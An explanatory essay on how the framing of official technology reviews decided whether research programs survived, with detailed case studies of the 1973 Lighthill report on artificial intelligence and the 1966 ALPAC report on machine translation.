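# How the framing of official technology reviews decided whether research programs survived

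## How an official review works and what its framing includes

An official review is an assessment of a technology or research program that a public body commissions to inform a decision. Governments commission one when they are paying for work whose promise their own officials cannot easily judge. The decision is usually whether to keep funding a program, redirect it or stop it. Panels have reviewed machine translation and artificial intelligence, and they have reviewed fusion energy many times since the 1960s. More recently, several governments have set up standing bodies to assess the most capable AI models. Their conclusions can affect a company's product as well as a public budget.

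The framing of an official review consists of the question reviewers must answer, what they compare the technology with, how long they give it to deliver, how much proof they require and what level of performance they count as success. Someone has to settle these choices before the reviewers can assess the evidence. Some have long claimed that the framing of several well-known reviews, more than the evidence, decided which research programs survived.

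### From commission to decision

Paxton and Rutter (2025), in *Reviewing reviews*, a study for the British think tank the Institute for Government, list eight reasons why ministers commission reviews. Some ministers want help with a problem they do not yet understand, and some want an outsider to look at a project in trouble, as Boris Johnson did with the HS2 rail line. Others already know what they want and need someone credible to recommend it. Gordon Brown, then UK chancellor, used the 2002 Wanless review of the National Health Service (NHS) to make the case for raising National Insurance contributions to fund more health spending.

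The commissioner then agrees the terms of reference, the written charge specifying what reviewers must answer, for whom and by when. The National Academies' *Our Study Process* describes one of the stricter arrangements. The Academies are a non-governmental institution that has advised the US government on science since Congress chartered it in 1863. Their staff and board members work out the exact questions with the sponsor, and a governing committee must approve them. The committee often changes the task and occasionally rejects a study as "inappropriately framed". Once the task and budget are final, the sponsor has no further control over the study.

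Reviewers may receive instructions beyond the written terms. Paxton and Rutter advise governments to give them clear direction in private as well, in conversation or by letter. This is sensible practice, but it makes it hard to learn later why a panel answered the question it did, because part of the framing may be in unpublished letters.

The choice of reviewers partly determines what question gets asked. According to Paxton and Rutter, Brown picked Derek Wanless over Adair Turner, who wanted to ask more fundamental questions about the health service. The National Academies screen committee members for financial conflicts of interest. They do not exclude people for having opinions, but try to balance the opinions on each committee.

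The panel next gathers evidence by reading the literature, taking submissions and hearing witnesses. It then deliberates, usually in private. The time a review takes varies widely. The Institute for Government looked at a sample of 66 independent reviews, on all kinds of policy, that UK governments commissioned between 2010 and 2024. It found that 38 took less than a year from commission to publication and two took more than four years.

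A review ends with a verdict, the reviewers' stated conclusion. Before the National Academies release a report, outside experts read the draft. Under the Academies' *Guidelines for the review of reports*, they judge whether the evidence is sound and whether the report answers its charge, not whether they agree with the findings. The question itself is checked early in the process, and a committee that later finds it poorly framed has little room to replace it, because the Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* requires every sponsor to agree to a substantive change of scope.

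Someone other than the reviewers makes the decision. The UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) says that policy decisions rest on a range of factors besides the members' advice. In the United States, federal advisory committees only advise unless a statute or a presidential directive gives them further duties.

### The five framing choices

The terms of reference can fix any of the five framing choices, and the reviewers make the rest, sometimes without saying so. The examples below use an invented ministry that has spent ten years funding a strawberry-picking robot.

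| Choice | What it settles | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | What the reviewers have to answer | The ministry wants to know whether farms should buy the robot, when it could have asked whether the research has taught engineers how to handle soft fruit. |
| Baseline | What the reviewers compare the technology with, such as a human worker, an existing method or an earlier model | The robot is slow beside an experienced picker and fast beside the robot of three years ago. |
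| Time horizon | The period within which the reviewers expect the technology to deliver | A panel that allows two years sees no prospect of a saleable robot, and a panel that allows fifteen sees a plausible route to one. |
| Standard of proof | How strong the evidence must be, and which side has to supply it | One panel will end the grant unless the developers can show a full season's work on a real farm, while another will renew it unless critics can show that the robot cannot work. |
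| Pass mark | The performance level that counts as success, or as danger, preferably fixed before testing | The ministry writes down in March that the robot must pick 90 percent of ripe fruit unbruised, so nobody can argue in August that 70 percent is close enough. |

Formal procedures cover some of these choices but not others. A committee that advises a US federal agency cannot meet until the agency has filed a charter for it. In *Preparing Federal Advisory Committee Charters* (2026), the General Services Administration, which oversees these committees, lists thirteen items that a charter must contain, including the committee's objectives and scope, the official who will receive its advice, its duration and the expertise it needs. The list does not include a baseline, a standard of proof or a pass mark. An agency may add these under "scope" but does not have to.

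The choices also constrain one another. A ministry that asks whether farms should buy the robot has more or less chosen the human worker as the baseline and a short time horizon. Framing should matter much less when the evidence runs heavily one way than when the case is close. Lord Burns, a former head of the UK Treasury who led several reviews, said the arguments on their subjects were "finely balanced, sort of 55–45". In such cases, a different baseline or burden of proof could easily change the verdict.

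Two of these choices changed in a US program to destroy incoming nuclear warheads in space by ramming them. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) describes its history. President Clinton tied deployment to performance, and in September 2000, after one hit in three attempts, he postponed the decision. The Bush administration dropped the performance threshold and planned to field whatever capability existed and improve it afterwards. The program's director said this approach "does not accommodate a hard requirement that may not be appropriate". The test results had also improved, with four hits in a row in 2001 and 2002, so dropping the threshold cannot explain the whole difference between the two presidents' decisions.

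After three failed flight tests, an independent team recommended in 2005 that engineers bear the burden of showing why a test should go ahead. Until then, the working assumption had been that someone had to show why it should not.

### Why a test result needs a judgement of similarity

Panels that assess a technology rely heavily on tests, and a branch of sociology studies what a test can show. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) traces this field to the 1980s, when scholars who had studied scientific experiments turned to technology. One of them, Trevor Pinch, treated the test as technology's counterpart to the experiment. The best-known study is Donald MacKenzie's 1989 work on the accuracy of American nuclear missiles, which the military tested by firing them from California at Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands.

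Pinch, Ashmore and Mulkay (1992), in *Technology, Testing, Text*, describe the argument over those missiles. People who trusted the missiles held that a test flight to a Pacific island was similar enough to a flight in a nuclear war that a missile that hit its test target could be expected to hit its wartime one. Doubters replied that war would be too different for the test result to apply. Both sides could accept the measurements and still disagree about similarity, so another flight to Kwajalein could not have settled the argument.

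MacKenzie concluded that tests are "always open to challenge" and that practitioners' conventions determine what counts as adequate testing. He did not think they mattered any less for being conventions. Even an accurate result can leave open what it is evidence about, so someone has to make that judgement and give reasons for it.

The reasons for a review's framing can be technical and still disputed. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies jet engines partly by firing birds into them from a cannon, a test that Downer (2009) examines in *Watching the Watchmaker*. The birds hit the engine at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft at takeoff and landing. Critics want 250 knots, the highest speed the rules allow below 10,000 feet, because they think a test should represent the worst case. The regulator answers that a faster bird would stress the fan blade less at its most vulnerable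 point, which the pilots' association doubts. Deciding which test is harder therefore depends on a theory of how the engine fails.

Missile defence shows how a test can be strong evidence on one question and almost none on another. In the flight tests that Spinardi describes, the defenders knew when and from where the attack would come, and the target carried a beacon or a satellite-positioning transmitter to help them track it. When there were decoys, they looked quite different from the warhead to the interceptor's infrared sensor. The general in charge of the program under Clinton said openly that the tests were meant to show that an interceptor could hit a warhead, and that they did little to test its ability to tell a warhead from a decoy. A hit was therefore good evidence that the interceptor could strike its target, but almost no evidence that it could defend a city against an enemy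 who used good decoys.

The same reasoning can excuse a failed trial. In the 1980s a research team tested a system in British hospitals that gave doctors and ward sisters their own budgets. The quantitative measures showed no sign that the system had changed how clinicians spent money. The team's report cited reorganization, staff changes and industrial action in the health service, and treated the conditions as too unusual for the results to count against the system. The official group that evaluated the work unanimously endorsed the system "in principle". Pinch, Ashmore and Mulkay remark that nothing could stop such a system from always succeeding in principle, and that someone needed to say under what conditions the trial would have failed. This is the practical argument for fixing in advance both the pass mark and the test conditions under which it applies.

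### The claim, and the evidence that would test it

The claim that framing decided which programs survived depends on two others, that the framing shaped the verdict and that the verdict decided whether the program survived. Either can be true without the other. The terms of reference may make a verdict almost inevitable, but the funder may then ignore it. Or the evidence may be so one-sided that any reasonable terms would have produced the same verdict, which the funder then follows.

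The best evidence that framing shaped a verdict is a pair of reviews in which panels answered different questions using much the same evidence and reached different conclusions. The hospital budgets come close to this within a single project. Pinch, Ashmore and Mulkay first judged the work as an experiment in saving money and found that it had achieved very little. They then judged the same facts as an exercise in learning how to introduce such systems and found significant progress. The link between framing and verdict would be weaker if panels with different terms of reference agreed, or if new evidence arrived between reviews.

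A subtler difficulty is that the framing and the verdict may have a common cause. A minister who has already decided can choose a narrow question and a sympathetic reviewer. The framing is then how the minister gets the verdict, but the reason for it predates the review. Wanless's appointment looks like an example.

Whether a verdict decided a program's survival is judged mainly from dates, documents and comparisons. The evidence supports a link if funding held steady until the report and then moved in the direction of the verdict, officials cited the verdict, and similar programs that had no review carried on as before. Funding that moved before the report counts against a link, especially if it moved as early as a year before the panel first met. But funders often know what is coming. Paxton and Rutter advise reviewers to make sure that nobody who will act on the findings is surprised by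 them, so a cut a few weeks before publication may still be an effect of the verdict.

Sometimes a government decides before a review is finished, and its decision shapes the verdict. One member of the hospital evaluation group told Pinch, Ashmore and Mulkay that the group had to report in a hurry because the government had already decided to press ahead.

Programs that survived a bad review are the clearest evidence against a link between reviews and survival. Missile defence is a similar case, though it survived failed tests rather than a critical panel report. An interceptor missed its target on 11 December 2002, and six days later President Bush ordered deployment. According to Spinardi, the system then went almost four years without a successful interception, but by January 2008 the United States had 24 interceptors in the ground.

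Reviews can also surprise the people who commission them. Brown agreed to a pensions commission only if its final report came after the 2005 election, when he might be able to bury it. According to Paxton and Rutter, the commission paved the way for major reform while he was prime minister.

Five cases illustrate the five framing choices. The Lighthill report, a British assessment of artificial intelligence from 1972–73, depended on the choice of question. The choice of comparison was central to the ALPAC report, which a US committee on machine translation published in 1966. Reviewers of magnetic fusion, the attempt to get energy from plasma held in place by magnets, have repeatedly had to choose a time horizon. Official panels on cold fusion, the 1989 claim that nuclear fusion could happen at room temperature on a laboratory bench, had to choose a standard of proof. The US speech understanding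 program of the 1970s had a pass mark before its researchers began work.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Several have dropped "safety" from their names, including Britain's, which is now the AI Security Institute. Its researchers face a problem similar to the missile testers'. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), they explain that a model's behaviour in a simulated scenario is informative only if the scenario is realistic enough to indicate how the model would behave in actual use.

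## Choosing the question: the Lighthill report on artificial intelligence

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of scientific research in British universities, was receiving more and more applications for work on artificial intelligence (AI). The applicants included engineers, mathematicians, psychologists and biologists, so no single committee could easily judge all the proposals. The two main groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, were also asking for expensive American computers. On 20 September 1971 the Council's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory. Lighthill agreed to report on the field.

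### What the Council asked for

The Council had particular reasons to worry about Edinburgh. A large SRC grant had helped to set up the university's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, directed by Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to studying the brain, and the psychologist Richard Gregory joined him there in 1967. Bushell (2025), in the Royal Society article *brain boxes*, describes how they fell out over administration and access to computers. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out of the department. By then the Council doubted that British AI was delivering what its researchers had promised.

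Lighthill wrote that the chairman wanted an independent report from someone outside AI with research experience in several disciplines. He accepted on the understanding that he would "simply describe how AI appears to a lay person" after two months of reading and discussion. Council members, most of whom were also lay people in this field, could use his account to prepare for the specialist reports. These terms left Lighthill to decide what to ask about AI.

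Lighthill did not choose the question entirely alone. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's private papers to reconstruct how the report was commissioned, and concluded that the Science Research Council gave "a preliminary steer" to a report that looked independent. Bushell, drawing on Agar, calls it quite a strong steer about the findings the Council expected, and mentions the Council's concern about the cost of the American machines.

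Lighthill worked mainly by reading, writing letters and talking to people. According to an estimate of his expenses, he spent 39 whole days on the job and charged £491.40. He thanked some fifty people by name. Michie objected that Lighthill had listed the leading Americans, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, because he had read their work, and had never asked for their opinions. The American effort in AI was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robotics work.

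The report is dated July 1972. The Council published it with four replies in April 1973 in *Artificial intelligence*, a "paper symposium" by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the full text. Bushell blames the report for the rapid loss of funding for basic AI research in Britain. The Council had needed advice on British grant applications, but the published version omits everything Lighthill had written about particular British research and presents his personal view of AI worldwide.

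### Three categories, one of them a bridge

Lighthill sorted the field by the purposes of the work rather than by its methods.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | How Lighthill judged it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: advanced automation | To replace people with machines in particular tasks | Reading printed characters, translating languages, packing containers, working out chemical structures | Against what conventional engineering had achieved in the same years |
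| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | To explain how the brains of people and animals work | Models of the cerebellum, of visual memory, of how people understand language | By its use to psychology and neurobiology, and its respect for their data |
| B: the bridge, or building robots | To mimic human abilities without replacing people in any useful job | Machines that coordinate eye and hand, programs that play chess or reason about blocks on a table | Mainly by what it gave to A and C |

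Lighthill argued that A and C had clear aims but little in common, so if they were the whole of AI, the Council could fund and organize them separately. AI was therefore a single field only if B joined them. But B, as he defined it, had no purpose of its own and was justified mainly by what it contributed to A and C. He found the results of twenty-five years of work on B more discouraging than those of A or C, and doubted whether AI was valid as "an integrated field of research". He expected the field to split over the next twenty-five years, as the useful parts of A moved closer to engineering and those of C to the life sciences.

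Much of this depends on which category gets the credit for a success. Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, was one of the best results of the period, and Lighthill counted it under A. He praised the programming languages that AI researchers had devised and acknowledged that work in B had contributed to them, but he counted them as spin-off under A. He also predicted that robots that proved good at practical tasks would become part of A and those that helped to explain human thinking would become part of C, so neither kind of success would count as evidence for B.

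Lighthill also counted failures in B, but not in A, against the idea of AI. He wrote that large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and he called machine translation the most notorious disappointment of all. Both fields belonged to A, yet he considered the mixed record of A and C typical of science as a whole and expected substantial progress in parts of both.

Lighthill was looking for a general-purpose program that could solve problems over a wide field, as people do, and such a program would presumably have changed his mind about category B. He found instead that programs worked only when their authors had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject.

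### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical explanation for why no general program existed was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program planning how to stack blocks can choose among ten moves at every step, there are a hundred plans of two moves and a million plans of six. A computer that checks a million plans a second needs one second to check all the six-move plans, nearly three hours for the ten-move plans and more than eleven days for the twelve-move plans. A computer ten times as fast can plan only one move further ahead in the same time. Lighthill therefore wrote that the explosion rapidly cancelled the advantage of better computers.

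A program with *b* choices at each step has *bᵈ* possible sequences of *d* steps. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) applies this formula to chess, assuming about 35 choices per turn and 80 turns, and gets roughly 10¹²³ sequences. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. At best it halves the exponent, which still leaves about 10⁶¹ sequences.

Lighthill was thinking especially of stored knowledge. A program that must choose which of its facts to combine has about a million possible groups to consider if it has twenty facts, and about a billion if it has thirty.

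He thought the field's disappointments came partly from researchers failing to recognize this problem. His critics answered that AI researchers had known about it for years and for that reason used heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down a search. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who largely agreed with Lighthill, gave the example of looking for a letter from the SRC in the file marked SRC. The rule can fail, but it saves reading every letter in the office.

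Lighthill used "heuristic" in a narrower sense, for programs that store a large amount of human knowledge about a type of problem. The best chess programs played like good English club players, but he credited this standard of play to the people who devised the formula for scoring positions. He wrote that the computer contributed only "its speed, reliability and biddability". He therefore gave programs little credit for intelligence if they used human knowledge, and those that did without it ran into the combinatorial explosion.

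Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, thought the origin of the knowledge did not matter, because one aim of the research was to find out how programs could use knowledge. McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, agreed. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), he wrote that nobody yet had a good general way of representing knowledge of the world in a computer, and that much of the field was working on this. He thought the field had discovered its next problem, which Lighthill had listed as a disappointment.

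McCarthy also caught Lighthill in a factual mistake. Lighthill believed, as early chess programmers had, that the scoring formula mattered most, but experiments had since shown that programs usually lost because they had failed to examine a line of play. An outsider with two months to review the field could easily miss this, but the mistake damaged his account of where a program's ability came from.

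### Where Lighthill put Winograd's program

One recent success strongly challenged Lighthill's categories. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had written a program that conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table. It accepted commands to stack them, queried commands that were ambiguous or impossible, and answered questions about what it had done. Lighthill reported that some researchers who had shared his pessimism regained their optimism when they read Winograd's thesis, and he devoted a postscript to it.

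Lighthill admired the program without reservation. He agreed that it could properly be called a robot, and that building it had succeeded to an extent "undreamt-of" among people who built machines with eyes and hands. By his own definition, this was a success for B. He nevertheless decided that its main contribution was to psycholinguistics, the study of how people use language, which belonged to C, and he did not change his view of B.

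Lighthill also had a reason for caution that did not depend on his categories. A large computer running very sophisticated software had been barely sufficient for slow conversation about a tabletop. He inferred that extending the method to a much wider subject would run into the combinatorial explosion. This was reasonable given the size of the program's world, and Sutherland could say only that nobody yet knew how far better heuristics would go.

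Lighthill had also written that "one swallow does not make a summer". Sutherland replied that Winograd's thesis was far from an isolated success. Winograd had drawn on ten years of earlier work in B, including PLANNER, a programming language developed mainly by Carl Hewitt, and a grammar similar to one by William Woods. If Sutherland was right, the thesis was evidence of a productive line of research, and Lighthill had credited its result to a neighbouring subject.

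### The purpose Lighthill left out

Sutherland accepted the division into three areas but said that B should stand for basic research. Its aim was to discover what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and what general principles they follow. Researchers in B need not ask whether a mechanism is the cheapest way to do a job, which matters to engineers in A, or whether any animal uses it, which matters to psychologists in C. Sutherland added that B had worked as a bridge, since most of the field's new concepts had passed from it to A and C.

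Michie made a similar case with a comparison from aerodynamics, Lighthill's own field. He wrote that robots were test equipment, like wind tunnels. Nobody would describe building wind tunnels as the link between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight, because the link is the science of aerodynamics. The corresponding science of intelligence was still primitive, and AI researchers were trying to create it.

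In McCarthy's view, the field's main scientific activity was the study of information and problem solving apart from both applications and living brains, and Lighthill's categories had no place for it. McCarthy argued that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. In *Outline of Debate Presentation*, his notes for a public debate with Lighthill, McCarthy (1973) complained that the report did not recognize this aim "even as a proposition to be refuted".

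The dispute is mainly about which purposes the research may serve. B has little to show if the only purposes are useful machines and knowledge of the nervous system. But a failed general-purpose program can count as an informative experiment for someone who accepts a third purpose, general knowledge of how intelligence can work. Lighthill left this purpose off his list without ever arguing that it was worthless or unattainable.

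Needham did argue the point, which makes him a more difficult opponent for AI's defenders than Lighthill. He took the search for general principles seriously and pointed to one success, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, but thought there was little more to find. He also thought AI didn't deserve credit for some of its supposed by-products. Sutherland had presented as recent the insight that a computer must consider a sentence's meaning before it can finish parsing it, but Needham had met the idea sixteen years earlier, when it was already old. He thought the label "artificial intelligence" was too vague to base any policy on, and that it would be equally disastrous to cut off everything under that name or to give it privileged access to money.

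Longuet-Higgins valued Lighthill's insistence on asking whether a project had technological or scientific aims, and which sciences it would enrich. His own answer was the sciences of human thought, for which he coined the name "cognitive science" in his reply. Bushell places him firmly on Lighthill's side, but on the main disagreement Longuet-Higgins expressed sympathy for Sutherland's redefinition of B, because he thought some general problems recurred across the study of the mind. His reply also had a personal background, since he had been in a dispute with Michie at Edinburgh.

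Michie attacked Lighthill's categories, but Agar found that Michie himself had drawn a very similar picture in a 1964 survey of British computing research. It showed a dumbbell with advanced computer science and automation at one end, computer-based research on the central nervous system at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly. The likeness makes this probable, though Agar cites no document in which Lighthill acknowledges it.

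Michie's map had placed machine intelligence inside the automation end, close to the bridge, and treated the bridge as a channel of communication. Lighthill's map placed a large body of research on the bridge, and he then asked what the bridge was for. On Michie's map, a dispute over the bridge would have threatened contact between the two subjects, but the research would still have belonged to automation.

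### The televised debate

In June 1973, the BBC staged a televised debate at the Royal Institution in London, where Lighthill faced Michie, Gregory and McCarthy (AIAI, *BBC TV*, 2017). The billing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, referred to earlier predictions that robots would compete with people over a wide range of activities by 2000.

The question changed again in the televised debate. The Council had needed to know which research to support, and Lighthill had reported on whether AI was one field. The debate was about whether a general-purpose robot was possible, a motion that invited Lighthill's opponents to defend the field's boldest forecasts. McCarthy planned to resist this. He wrote in his notes that it should be enough to show that there are real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments can help to answer them.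 He also asked why anyone should declare the field a failure after only 25 years.

McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, recalled an exchange that the broadcast left out. He told Lighthill that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it, and Lighthill, whose own subject was fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. Soon after the broadcast, McCarthy (1974) had given the programme's producer a milder account in a letter, writing that Lighthill called hydrodynamics "to some extent played out". The earlier account is probably closer to what Lighthill said. Even in that version he was hard on his own subject, so simple prejudice against AI is a poor explanation of his verdict.

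### A fair judgment or a built-in verdict

The first argument that Lighthill was fair concerns the field's own predictions. In 1972, scientists he respected wrote to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. Earlier predictions of this kind had failed, and he thought it fair to hold the field to them while some of its members were still making new ones. Sutherland objected that wild forecasts have no bearing on the merit of the work. That is true of the science, but less true of a funding decision that relies on forecasts. Lighthill also reported a general view, which proved correct, that nobody in the twentieth century would develop highly general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge.

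Lighthill's opponents also conceded weaknesses in the field. McCarthy called AI "only moderately successful" and complained about researchers who made a computer do something new and published the result without explaining how it worked. Sutherland, who defended basic AI more fully than anyone else in the symposium, thought that Britain had little first-class work in it and that much of the British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million. Any panel that judged the quality of British AI in 1972 might well have given the Council a discouraging assessment.

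Sutherland's advice followed from his view of B. He wanted the Council to send young researchers to America, support any promising individual for five to seven years and buy a compatible American computer. Lighthill's view led to closer ties between A and industry and between C and biology, with little work in B between them. The two men agreed about most of the disappointments but gave different advice because they disagreed about the purpose of the work.

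Another official review is further evidence that framing mattered. In 1972 a long-range panel of the SRC's own Computing Science Committee considered the machine-oriented part of AI, roughly Lighthill's categories A and B together, and recommended special encouragement for it. Comparing the two reviews is close to an ideal test of framing, because they covered much the same work in the same year for the same sponsor. But the reviewers differed as well as the question, and the panel's computer professionals had more to gain from a favourable answer. Longuet-Higgins was also scathing about the panel's framing. It had grouped several unrelated subjects as "machine intelligence" because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought, and he said that analytical chemistry would qualify on the same grounds.

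Agar explains the verdict mainly by a principle that Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems, and less by the Council's steer. Lighthill once delayed a founding paper on aircraft noise for sixteen months so that he could rewrite it for engine designers, and he had already co-written a sceptical minority report on fusion research in 1966. Given this history, he was likely to expect any field to serve an application or an established science. The Council's choice of Lighthill probably did more to determine the verdict than any hint about what it hoped to read.

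Lighthill's later letters suggest that he saw the quarrels at Edinburgh as part of the problem. In 1982 he wrote to the Council's chairman that his report had helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to reorganize it while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was defending his record a decade later, so this is weak evidence of his intentions in 1972. But it does show that he counted a change in one department as a benefit of a report whose published version never mentioned that department's work.

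Lighthill fairly judged that AI had not delivered what its researchers promised, and critics who rejected his categories largely agreed. His conclusion that AI lacked unity depended heavily on a list of purposes that left out the one its leading researchers said they were pursuing.

### Checking the question and the reviewer

A commissioner can test a question before anyone gathers evidence by writing down each answer the reviewer might give and the decision that would follow. If every answer leads to the same decision, or to none, the question needs rewriting. The Science Research Council had to decide on particular grants and a computer. Knowing whether AI was one field could not settle either decision, since a field can lack unity and still contain a group worth funding.

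The reviewer should also test the categories. The researchers under review should state the purpose of their work in their own words, and the reviewer should either include that purpose or explain in the report why it does not count. The reviewer can also check where the proposed categories put a result that everyone admires. Checking Winograd's program would have quickly revealed the problem, because it met the definition of B but Lighthill credited it to C.

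An outsider like Lighthill has no grant to protect. This was an advantage in 1971, whereas Michie's reply to the report included a plea for an American computer, and Sutherland's university wanted one too. But an outsider still has opinions about what research is for, which a commissioner can find in earlier reports and speeches. The commissioner can also ask candidates which parts of their own field they would stop funding. A good partner for an outsider is an expert who has no claim on the sponsor's budget. The Council heard from such experts only after publication, when Nils Nilsson and ten other researchers at American institutions, who had a stake in AI's reputation but not in the Council's grants, wrote to Flowers in May 1973.

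Private guidance to a reviewer can be legitimate, as the Institute for Government's advice to ministers assumes. A commissioner who gives it should put it in writing and publish it with the report, so that readers can compare what the sponsor hoped for with what the reviewer found. Historians did not learn that the Council had given Lighthill such guidance until they could read his papers.

Experts should also see the draft in time to correct it. Sutherland finished his comments in August 1972, eight months before the Council published the symposium, but the published text still contained the mistake about chess programs. McCarthy's correction appeared in a journal the following year.

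## Choosing the comparison: the ALPAC report on machine translation

Six years before Lighthill called machine translation the most notorious disappointment of all, a committee in Washington had examined it much more closely than he did. By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had been funding machine translation research, mostly from Russian into English, for about a decade. The joint group they had set up to coordinate the work wanted technical advice, so the NSF's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three agencies to form a committee.

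The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who later attacked speech recognition research too. The other members included linguists, a psychologist and a computer scientist. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that two of them, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with its progress. The committee also heard from researchers still working in the field, so it was much better informed about its subject than Lighthill was about his.

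### Two grounds for support

In the preface to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee named two grounds on which an agency could justify funding the research. The agency could support an intellectually challenging field broadly relevant to its mission, or work that clearly promised to cut costs early, improve performance substantially or meet an operational need. The committee observed that practical aims had motivated much of the spending, and it judged machine translation on the practical ground.

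The committee judged machine translation research as a way to get documents translated, so it compared the machines with the human translators who already did the job. If it had judged the research as a way to learn how language works, it would have had to compare that research with other ways of studying language.

It is reasonable to judge a program by the purpose its sponsors paid for, and the committee, unlike Lighthill, told its readers which purpose it was leaving aside. Its reasoning suits the Defense Department and the CIA better than the NSF, a science agency that had supplied about a third of the roughly $20 million spent. The reviewers also committed themselves to a short time horizon by using the word "early".

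On intellectual grounds, the committee wanted agencies to support a neighbouring subject, computational linguistics, which uses computers to study language. They were to fund it as science, whatever it might contribute to practical translation. The committee also wrote that by far the most important result of work on machine translation had been its effect on linguistics. Lighthill would later do something similar with Winograd's program, crediting one field's best result to a neighbouring field.

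Some at the Academy feared that readers would miss the distinction and agencies would stop funding computational linguistics as well. Pierce therefore wrote a statement proposing $2.5 to $3 million a year for the field at four or five centres, which the Academy printed at the front of the report.

### How the committee measured the need

ALPAC looked almost entirely at the English translations needed by the US government and by scientists who read government-funded translations. It found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a federal office that sent documents to specialists working part-time at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time translator. The committee questioned 45 information centres that had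 earlier complained of too few translators, and 25 replied. Nine clearly confirmed the complaint, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorized posts and only one blamed a lack of qualified people.

These facts support the finding that the government could hire more translators if it wanted them, but they don't by themselves show that nobody needed more translation, as the committee concluded. One federal program gave translations away, and demand for them was five times what it could supply. The committee dismissed this evidence because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". That objection is fair, since people ask for free things they would never buy, but requests at the going price leave out people who would buy only at a lower one. Machine translation was meant to make translation cheaper, so the demand that mattered was the demand at a lower price, which the committee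 never estimated.

ALPAC even suspected that the government was translating too much. It cited a 1962 study in which referees for American journals judged translated Soviet articles as if they were submissions. The referees would have accepted 31 percent of the physiology articles, 23 percent of the biophysics articles and 76 percent of the cancer articles. The study measured whether the articles were good enough to publish in America, but an American scientist or intelligence analyst might still want to know what a mediocre Soviet laboratory was doing.

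The committee had better evidence on intelligence work. It had met no intelligence organization asking for more money for human translation, and it had heard that analysts had no time to read more than they already received. If so, cheaper translation would have helped them little. The committee concluded that there was "no emergency in the field of translation", and wrote that its attitude might have been different if it had found a pressing need.

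### Carroll's rating experiment

The government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so the committee's psychologist, John Carroll of Harvard, devised one. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) describes how he used six English versions of a Russian book on cybernetics, *Machine and Thought*. People had made three of the versions, and three different computer programs had made the others. One of the human translations was published and supposedly careful, while the other two were rapid versions that the translators had apparently dictated as they read the Russian. Carroll drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all.

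John B. Carroll judged translations by their intelligibility and their fidelity to the original. To make the intelligibility scale, he sorted about 200 sentences into nine piles that seemed to him equally far apart, then wrote a description of each pile. A sentence rated 9 reads like ordinary text, the general idea of a 5 becomes clear only after considerable study, and a 1 is hopelessly unintelligible. To measure fidelity, he had raters study a translated sentence, then read the original and score how much it added. If the original added a great deal, the translation had lost or distorted the meaning.

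Eighteen raters were Harvard science students who knew no Russian and had scored very high on a test of verbal ability. They checked fidelity against an especially careful new English translation, which Carroll had commissioned because he had found misleading passages in the published one. Another eighteen raters read scientific Russian well and checked fidelity against the original Russian. Each rater saw only one version of any sentence, with the sentences in random order and out of context. The raters knew that machines had produced some of the sentences but not which ones.

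| Translation | Mean intelligibility, rated by readers without Russian |
| --- | --- |
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, rapid | 8.21 |
| Human, rapid | 7.36 |
| Machine | 5.72 |
| Machine | 5.50 |
| Machine | 4.73 |

The fidelity scores put the translations in almost the same order, and so did the time raters spent on each sentence. Carroll noted that some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, but every human translation was clearly better on average than every machine translation.

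Some of his choices helped the human translators a little. He dropped sentences that any version had left out through obvious carelessness, because he thought managers could prevent it. But a few dropped sentences could not account for the gap of more than a point and a half between the worst human version and the best machine version. The experiment is strong evidence that unedited machine output was poor. It also shows that a quick human translation could be as readable as a careful one, since the difference between the top two scores was not statistically significant.

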